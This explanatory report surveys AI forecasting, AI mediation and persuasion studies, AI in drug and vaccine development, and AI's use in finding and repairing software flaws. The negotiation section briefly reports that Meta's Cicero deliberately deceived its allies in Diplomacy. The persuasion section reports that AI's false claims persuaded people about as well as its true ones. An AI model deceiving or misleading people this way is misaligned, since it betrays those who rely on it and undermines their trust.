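AI forecasting systems are mostly general language models with additional software around them. One of the best, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller questions and search queries, collects recent documents and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then estimate the probability, and another reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

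AI forecasting systems can read far more than a person can. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, the system can do research that would take him a week. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Developers can also test a system on a past event using only information from before it happened, compare the forecast with the outcome, change the instructions and try again, which a person can't do because they would remember the answer.

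The Forecasting Research Institute runs a forecasting test called ForecastBench. Software generates some of the questions from data such as share prices and conflict records. Others come from prediction markets and more often require judgement about one-off events. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before.

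The test's scale runs from 0 to 100, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect, according to Epoch AI. Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* reports scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for the company's own model, which was then in fourth place. Roughly, the superforecasters' probabilities typically missed the outcome by 31 percentage points and the model's by 32.

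Good Judgment, the company that sells the superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Since then the systems have answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. With many systems entering every two weeks, one may also score best by luck. *The Copier Line* adds that the superforecasters' score on market questions rests on only 57 questions, yet counts as much as their score on 521 data questions. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned to test superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

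Live contests don't rely on old human scores. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched a new series of tests and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. But the cup's human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters.

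*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a stricter comparison between ten professionals and the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four professionals still beat every AI system. So on questions that resolve within a few months, a team of good AI forecasters is about as accurate as a team of very good people, and it costs much less.

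### Questions without precedent

Good forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and adjust it for the case at hand. This works for elections and oil prices. A mirror bacterium has never escaped from a laboratory, but a base rate of zero shows at most that such escapes are uncommon.

Governments also need to know what would happen if they acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a ban on some kind of research halves the chance of an outbreak, from 4% to 2% in alarming years and from 0.4% to 0.2% in calm ones. Suppose also that the two kinds of year are equally common, and that governments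 impose the ban in 80% of alarming years but only 20% of calm ones. The chance of an outbreak is then 1.64% in years with a ban and 1.12% in years without. Someone who compared only these two figures would conclude that the ban was harmful.

The solution is to make separate forecasts for alarming and calm years. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, and forecasting them all would exhaust a human team but be easy for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, though no one has published a study of how well it works. Researchers at the institute plan to test the idea on a strategy game, because they can replay a game from the same point with one thing changed.

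AI progress has been unusually hard to predict. Earlier in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, in 2026. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among a series of underestimates. Some experts attribute the series to a single run of bad luck, since all the forecasts concern the same trend. Others suspect that forecasting from base rates works badly when a technology is changing so fast. If they are right, forecasts made by AI will be least reliable for the danger that is changing fastest.

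AI's skill at long-range forecasting is largely untested, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Researchers can test them on old questions, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that many claims of AI beating superforecasters rest on such tests. But a model may have learned the outcome during training or may find it on a web page written after the event. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI forecasting company, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement is still better for forecasts years ahead.

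### Can AI help people agree?

Foreseeing a danger does little good unless enough people accept a response. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that drafts statements a divided group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

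The system works like a mediator who talks to each side in private. Typically, five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the participants the top drafts. The participants then rank those drafts themselves, write criticisms of the favourite and receive revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

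The study had 5,734 participants in Britain. In each of 75 groups, the researchers also trained one member as a mediator and offered a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the AI's. The groups chose the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer on average, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers allowed for length. None of the human mediators was a professional, so the result doesn't show that AI can do better than an experienced diplomat.

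The groups also became less divided. In the main experiments, the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points, as if one person in 25 had moved from the minority to the majority. Reading one another's opinions without a mediator had no such effect. But opinions seem to have converged just as much in the rounds that human mediators won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general. The AI's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds and could in principle handle hundreds of people at once.

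Tessler and colleagues then held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not move. In the earlier experiments, the revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group, which is some reassurance that the system does not simply favor the majority. However, the system cannot check facts, and the assembly heard no expert witnesses. Unlike governments that restrict an industry, the participants also did not have to bear the consequences of what they agreed on.

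A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, illustrates how faster deliberation could help with the example of American doctors, patients and officials, who took 20 years of consultation to agree on a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys. The essay also warns that the model might misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen relationships between people in a debate, which private exchanges with a machine might not do.

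### Negotiation and treaty monitoring

AI has already negotiated where the stakes are low, but no AI is known to have negotiated an arms treaty. Walmart managers reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022 that a chatbot in a trial had reached deals with 64% of 89 suppliers, in an average of 11 days. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, finished in the top tenth of players who had entered more than one game of Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances by talking. Other researchers later found that it had deliberately deceived some of its allies.

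Forethought suggests that AI could process information that negotiators want to keep from each other. Suppose one country would accept at most 12 inspections a year and its rival wants at least eight. Ten would suit both, but the talks could fail if each side concealed its limit to get a better deal. An AI mediator could receive both limits in confidence and propose ten. But the countries might lie to the mediator too. If one claimed a maximum of nine and the other a minimum of 11, the mediator would find no deal.

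In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on bargaining between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation, when either might value the goods more. If both can lie or walk away and no outsider subsidizes the trade, no procedure can secure every worthwhile trade. An AI mediator would face the same limit, but it could still help by searching through thousands of possible deals that combine many issues.

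Treaty monitoring has a longer record. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions. In 2013 Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth described NET-VISA, a program that calculates which combination of earthquakes and explosions would best explain the signals. It missed about 60% fewer events than the software then in use, and found some that human analysts had overlooked. NET-VISA is a narrow tool, far from advanced AI. Yet even with better monitoring, the treaty has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

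AI inspectors are still only a proposal. They would examine a secret site and report only whether it broke the rules. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts worked on simpler devices that would measure the plutonium in a weapon component and show only a green or red light. One difficulty was convincing each country that the other had not tampered with the device. An AI inspector would be harder to trust than these devices, because nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its parameters.

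### Persuasion

AI systems that explain forecasts and draft compromises can also change people's minds for worse reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the conversations, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated the policy again. Others had a neutral chat, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened without persuasion.

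| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p.

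The AI seems to have won because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

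An official who finds an AI's explanation convincing therefore has little reason to think it is correct. Knowing the subject helps only a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among the less informed. But the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and officials may be more sceptical of an unfamiliar adviser. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect could no longer be distinguished from zero. A temporary effect can still influence a single decision, though, if it lasts until the official makes it.

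To reduce this danger, governments can require AI developers to publish their systems' track records, so that officials can judge a system by its past forecasts instead of its eloquence. This works when forecasts can be checked often and soon, but not for disasters expected once in a century. They can also require sources that staff can check and an explanation of how a mediator weighs each opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that keeping AI advice short enough for people to check every claim would help too.

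Consulting several systems helps only if they make different mistakes. Averaging ten equally good forecasts cuts the variance of the error by 90% if their errors are independent, but by only 36% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, adding more systems could never cut it by more than 40%. Systems built on the same few language models, trained on much the same text, could easily have errors that correlated. Adding weak systems can also make the combined forecast worse. In Wilson's comparison, the ten best AI systems nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 lost to them by 12 points.

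### Will governments use the advice?

So far there is little public evidence that governments rely on AI forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic has worked for the British government, but not what the government did with the results. Hedge funds are the quickest buyers because they can profit from a good forecast immediately. Accuracy alone has not persuaded officials in the past. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about ten years and closed it in 2020. *Telling the Future* suggests that using forecasts well may now be harder than producing them.

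A forecast has practical value only if it changes what someone does. Suppose a flood defence costs £1 million and would prevent £20 million of damage. It is worth building if the chance of a flood exceeds 5%. A better forecast that raises the estimate from 3% to 8% should therefore change the decision, but one that raises it from 1% to 2% should not. Even at 8%, there is a 92% chance that no flood will come, and a minister who built the defence may then have to explain the wasted money to voters.

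Governments can make this easier by deciding in advance what they will do at a given probability, much as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. In July 2020, a United Nations fund released $5.2 million to help people in Bangladesh within hours of a forecast of severe flooding, before the river reached its peak. Ashley Pople and colleagues later found that households that received cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The fund used ordinary weather and river models. Officials had agreed on the trigger and the spending beforehand, which they could do because flood forecasters have a long record that anyone can check. No forecaster, human or AI, has a comparable record of predicting engineered pandemics or the loss of control over AI.

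## How much can AI speed up medicine and pandemic defence?

If nobody can reliably forecast the next pandemic, much depends on how fast people can develop vaccines and drugs once it starts. Faster medicine is also a common argument against slowing AI down. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that AI's advocates relied on this argument in the September 2026 debate.

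In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would achieve in five to ten years what biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. That period starts only once "powerful AI" exists, meaning roughly millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In 2026 he wrote that such AI was likely if progress continued for another year or two. The record of today's AI-designed drugs therefore can't refute his forecast, but it shows where the delays are.

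Amodei himself lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the slow pace of experiments (cells grow and animals age at their own speed), a shortage of good data, the extreme complexity of living things, human constraints such as laws and trial rules, and the laws of physics. He still expects a tenfold gain because he thinks about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to see its use. He infers that a shortage of cleverness caused the delay. Hindsight may make this argument look stronger than it is, since it is easy to forget discoveries that had to wait for an instrument or a long experiment.

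He has since made both bolder and more careful statements. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that clinical trials might eventually take one year, according to Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. On November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said only that AI could "substantially" accelerate trials and experiments, which would still take time.

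### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, most often a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the protein does, then test it in cells and animals. Phase I trials check its safety in a small number of people. Phase II trials test for signs that it works, and Phase III trials are meant to confirm this in hundreds or thousands of patients.

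In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Paul, Mytelka and colleagues estimated the length and success rate of each stage of drug development. More recent success rates from the data company Citeline, quoted in A&O Shearman's *AI In Life Sciences* (2026), are lower.

| Stage | Years | Success rate, 2010 estimate | Success rate, Citeline 2024 | Main help from AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 51% | – | Suggesting targets, designing molecules |
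| Tests in cells and animals | 1 | 69% | – | Predicting harmful effects |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 54% | 47% | Supplying better-behaved molecules |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 34% | 28% | Little |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 70% | 55% | Finding hospitals and volunteers |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% | – | Drafting and checking documents |

On the 2010 figures, about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Citeline puts the share at 6.7%.

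AI has made the most difference before trials begin. Several large drugmakers say it has cut the time to produce a new molecule and bring it into trials by as much as half, according to *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA. Novo Nordisk says it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight, which would shorten the work from 64 weeks to about 12. Novartis says it now takes 18 months to two years to go from starting a project to having a drug candidate, down from three years.

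Nobody outside the companies has checked these figures, and companies are likely to mention their best projects. But the figures are similar to those smaller firms report. Recursion, which built its business on AI, took 18 months to bring a cancer drug into human trials, compared with an industry average of 42, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI-driven drug discovery picks up as FDA pushes to reduce animal testing* (2025).

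AI saves less time once patients are involved. When Novartis planned a 14,000-person heart trial in 2023, AI let it choose the sites in a two-hour meeting instead of over four to six weeks (Fick and Erman, 2026, *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials and regulatory submissions*). GSK hopes to make its trials 15% faster with AI and other digital tools. Sanofi says that AI let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, which saved at least a year. Mene Pangalos, a former research head at AstraZeneca, puts the gain at "a year or two" and says that AI is not turning a seven-year process into a one-year one (Waight, *Cash in as the pharmaceutical industry gets an AI boost*).

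### Faster discovery or fewer failures?

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including four years of work before human trials. If AI made that early work ten times faster, it would take about five months, and the drug would still take 8.4 years in total. Making the early work instant would save only another five months.

If AI instead raised the share of candidates that win approval from 12% to 24%, without changing the timetable, the same trials would produce twice as many drugs. The United States approves about 50 new drugs a year. Getting each one 3.6 years sooner would mean that, at any time, patients had about 180 drugs they would otherwise still be waiting for, but that number would not grow. Doubling the success rate would add 50 extra drugs every year, and the total would pass 180 in less than four years.

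Phase II is the obvious place to look for such an improvement because it has the highest failure rate. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials do fit their locks. They fail because opening the lock doesn't help the patient, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. For many diseases, scientists don't know which target a drug should act on.

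Amodei argues that better drugs would also make trials faster, because much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. Statistics partly support him, since a trial needs roughly 400 patients in each group to detect a small benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 25 to detect one of 0.8. Asimov Press replies that a trial's chance of success is separate from its speed. Doctors still have to recruit patients, and a drug needs time to act and to cause side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. Highly effective drugs could therefore make Phase II much faster without similarly speeding up the search for rare harms.

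Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, expects much less from AI than Amodei does, although he sits on Anthropic's board. He thinks AI could cut average development time from 12 years to eight within a decade, and hopes it will raise the approval rate from 8% to 12%. Together, these changes would produce 50% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, an average of four years sooner. That would be a major advance for medicine, but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

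### Results in patients

The best-known journal study of AI-derived drugs is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues. They found that 21 of 24 molecules had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, and that four of ten had succeeded in Phase II. Because the Phase II sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

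People have described that 40% as both a success and a disappointment. The investment data firm PitchBook called it an improvement on a recent industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares it with older rates of around 40% and sees no change. Ten cases are too few to show whether the rate has improved, since telling a true rate of 40% from one of 28% with reasonable confidence would take about 115 completed programmes. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites a 2026 conference analysis that counted 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials, of which only eight had completed Phase II.

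The Phase I result is more convincing but may have an ordinary explanation. Phase I mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug and how their bodies absorb it, and AI companies have often chosen targets whose biology is familiar. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the advantage might not last into later trials. Primack and Rychlewski report that a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

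Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, is the strongest single case. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to find the target and another to propose molecules, which human chemists made and tested. Xu and colleagues reported the Phase II trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Over 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. A Phase III trial is now treating 320 patients in China for a year each and should finish at the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*.

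Rentosertib also illustrates the bottleneck. Insilico says it reached a drug candidate in 18 months instead of the usual four and a half years (Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*). But the work began in 2019, so the programme will have taken about ten years by the time the Phase III trial ends.

About 175 AI-originated drugs have entered human trials, but none has yet won American approval, according to The Business Times' *AI for life science*. This is weak evidence against them, because few have had time to finish. The first approval might come soon, if zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Takeda is waiting for a decision on this psoriasis pill, which the software company Schrödinger helped to design by combining physics simulations with machine learning. Schrödinger's chief executive says the public didn't hear about this "because we weren't calling it AI". Takeda's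 research chief told Reuters that human genetics had revealed the target and that machine learning had helped to "polish" the molecule, according to KSL. On that account, experienced chemists succeeded by using a narrow tool. We would therefore learn quite a lot from an approval about how far drugmakers can get without advanced AI, but little about what advanced AI could do.

More drug candidates could make things worse for a while. In October 2026 Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who believes in AI drug discovery, predicted three to five years of "indigestion" for the industry. As Pearlman recounts, Booth counted more than 100 drug programmes against each of the eight most popular targets. He expects AI to worsen the crowding because it works best on familiar biology. These programmes will compete for the same laboratories and patients, and many will produce drugs no better than existing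 ones. Patients may still gain if the best drug in a crowded field wins.

Booth's title echoes a 2001 report that predicted similar trouble from the flood of new targets after the human genome was sequenced. This kind of disappointment has a longer history. Waight notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* points out that gene sequencing, automated screening and computer-aided design all arrived during that decline without reversing it. *Uneven Frontiers*, by a16z, an investment firm with money in the field, says the number of candidates has roughly doubled in the past decade while approvals have stayed flat.

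Extra candidates would be much more useful if companies could screen them before the trials. Suppose that 12% of candidates would succeed, and that a computer model passes 80% of those and 35% of the failures. About 24% of the drugs that passed would then succeed, which is the doubling described above. Companies would need about two and a half times as many candidates to fill the same number of trial places, and AI could supply them.

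Some start-ups already claim to do this by simulating trials. BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its predictions for several trials in July 2026 and has been right about five of the six reported so far. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time. A scientist at Biogen, whose lupus drug BioinvestGPT expects to fail, objects that software trained on past trials will tend to predict failure for any disease with few successful drugs. Using such software to screen drugs could rule out the treatments patients most need. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, says there are still no good computer models of patients, though he would not be surprised if Phase III results became predictable within five years.

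### Vaccines in a pandemic

In a pandemic, a few months can matter more than the long-run supply of drugs, because the disease keeps spreading while researchers work. During COVID-19, governments and companies were in as much of a hurry as they have ever been. Scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and the United States authorised Moderna's vaccine for emergency use 342 days later.

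| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing it | January 11 to 13 | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses | January 13 to March 16 | 63 |
| Early trials, until Phase III began | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Phase III, until the first results | July 27 to November 16 | 112 |
| Further safety data and authorisation | November 16 to December 18 | 32 |

Designing the vaccine took two days because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. Better AI could have saved almost no time there, but the trials took more than eight months. The first Phase III analysis had to wait until at least 53 volunteers had caught COVID-19, so that researchers could see how many of them had received the vaccine. Cases were rising so fast by then that the analysis included 95. AI might have helped researchers place trials where infections were about to rise.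 Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the vaccines after about two months, but they would have had to accept much less evidence.

South Korea approved another COVID-19 vaccine, SKYCovione, in June 2022. Scientists at the University of Washington had used software to design its protein particle from scratch, but the vaccine arrived a year and a half after the first ones.

The goal of the 100 Days Mission is to have a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, proposed the goal and the G7 governments endorsed it in 2021. Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting it for COVID-19 would have prevented about 8 million deaths. CEPI wants to do most of the work before an outbreak, by developing prototype vaccines for the virus families that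 infect people and keeping trial networks and factories on standby. Regulators might then judge a new version of a prototype largely by the immune response it produces, instead of waiting to see how many trial volunteers fall ill.

AI could help choose which part of each virus a prototype vaccine should imitate, and predict how the virus might mutate. The rest of the plan depends mainly on money and on agreements made in advance. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments shows how much organisation alone can achieve. Its leaders used a very simple protocol in ordinary hospitals and enrolled their first patient nine days after drafting it. Within three months they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

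Distributing Covid vaccines took longer than any of the laboratory work. At the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and faster vaccine design would not have changed who got the first doses.

### Detection and DNA orders

If infections double every four days, a warning 12 days earlier gives officials one eighth as many cases to deal with. AI can search news reports, hospital records and the genetic material in sewage for signs of an unfamiliar disease. On December 30, 2019, an automated system called HealthMap flagged reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, but rated their seriousness only three out of five. ProMED, a network of human experts, sent out a more detailed warning about half an hour later. The WHO declared an international emergency on January 30. A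 better detector might have given a clearer warning, but the first alarms had already gone out a month before the declaration.

Screening DNA orders could stop some attacks before they begin. Many companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. But AI design tools can propose proteins that differ from a dangerous one in sequence and may still work in the same way. In *Science* in 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that screening software missed many such designs. They worked with the software's makers to improve it, and it then caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to work. They ran these tests on computers and did not make the proteins.

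AI posed the threat and partly motivated the repair. In this case, defenders found the flaw first because they went looking for it. But better software doesn't help when a supplier doesn't screen. Much screening is still voluntary, and only governments can require it of everyone.

### Help for would-be attackers

Attackers don't need Phase III trials or a regulator's approval, so they may not face the delays that slow medicine. Semafor reports that Amodei's own January 2026 essay listed the creation of bioweapons by individuals among the ways AI could lead to disaster.

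AI already does well enough on written tests to justify concern. In 2025 Götting and colleagues gave models and expert virologists difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. But answering questions is easier than making an experiment work, which often takes manual skill learned by practice.

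In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience about eight weeks to attempt basic tasks related to virus research. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

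This is some evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. However, so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who might need help with only one difficult step. The models were more than a year old by late 2026, and no comparable laboratory trial has tested their successors.

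Governments can prepare without knowing how much AI helps attackers. Good masks and cleaner air in public buildings work against many airborne diseases, natural or engineered. Nobody has to design or test these measures after an outbreak begins, and governments can stockpile masks and buy air-cleaning equipment now without advanced AI.

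## Does AI help defenders more than attackers in computer security?

Computer security offers much better evidence than biology on whether AI favours defence or attack. Attackers and defenders both used strong models on real systems throughout 2026, and several organisations counted the results. Programmers can also write and release a fix within days, without years of trials, so AI-aided defence should show benefits sooner here than in medicine.

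### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

A security flaw is a mistake in software that lets someone do what they shouldn't, such as read other people's data or take control of a machine. Removing one takes four steps. First, a researcher finds the flaw and checks that it is real. Second, the researcher reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who may be a company's staff or a few volunteers. Third, the maintainers write a repair, usually called a patch, and test that it doesn't break anything else. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. Most flaws receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so that people know they are discussing the same one.

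Researchers normally keep a flaw secret while the maintainers repair it. By convention they publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair comes out if that is sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The repair protects people who install it, but it also shows attackers where to look in everyone else's copy, because anyone can compare the new version of the software with the old one. Fixing a flaw "sets a timer" for attackers to exploit it, as the Hindustan Times puts it, and AI helps them compare the two versions faster.

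The median delay between the publication of a security flaw and the first attack using it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). It has fallen further since the summer.

### The repair queue

Suppose researchers find 400 flaws a month and maintainers repair 300. The backlog of known, unrepaired flaws grows by 100 a month. If AI raises the number found to 800 a month but the number repaired to only 400, the backlog grows by 400 a month, even though maintainers are repairing more flaws. As with drug trials, speeding up the first step, here finding flaws, mostly lengthens the queue for the next.

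The backlog shrinks only if maintainers repair flaws faster than new ones are found. Repairs could speed up if maintainers got more staff, or if AI wrote repairs good enough for them to accept quickly. Discovery would slow down if the flaws started to run out. Suppose the software contains 9,600 flaws and nobody adds new ones. Without AI, the backlog would peak at 2,400 after 24 months, and the maintainers would finish after 32 months. With AI, it would peak at 4,800 after 12 months, but they would finish after 24 months.

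Which is better depends on whether attackers can find flaws themselves. If they learn about flaws only from leaks and published repairs, the larger backlog is the main danger. If they have equally good AI, they can find flaws that no defender knows about yet, and how soon maintainers repair everything matters more. Some evidence supports the second case. In 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in the Firefox browser, and its makers repaired it two days before a contest to break into popular software. Five of the six entrants who had planned to attack Firefox then withdrew, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which suggests that several of them had been relying on the repaired flaw.

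### Glasswing and Patch the Planet

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). It gave them Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Roughly a month later, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical.

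Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures for most steps of the process.

| Step | Who did it | Serious open-source flaws by May 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Mythos Preview | 6,202, by the model's own estimate |
| Check | Six security firms and Anthropic | 1,752 checked, 1,094 confirmed as serious |
| Report | Anthropic and the firms | 530, some of them unchecked |
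| Repair | The projects' maintainers | 75 |
| Install | Everyone who runs the software | No figure |

About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, though many were less serious than the model had estimated. Maintainers had repaired 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to them, or about 6% (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Anthropic notes that most of the 90-day periods had not run out and that it may have missed some repairs. But it also says maintainers were overloaded. They took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

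Organisations that repaired their own code did better. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker, publicly available model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations had paid staff and didn't have to rely on volunteers, which suggests that open-source software is repaired slowly partly because of a shortage of money.

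Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that the company would not release the details. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws after five months and found many discrepancies, though it considers AI tools for finding flaws extremely useful. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that by November 9 VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only 442 entries in the CVE catalogue, about 0.5% of the year's total. Partners may have repaired many more flaws in their own products without crediting Anthropic, but outsiders cannot confirm the figure of 10,000.

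OpenAI's Patch the Planet, announced in June, focuses on what happens after a flaw is found. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check every suspected flaw by hand before reporting it, because AI models still produce many false alarms. They also remove duplicates and help write the repairs, and each project's maintainers decide what to accept. In the first week, the engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

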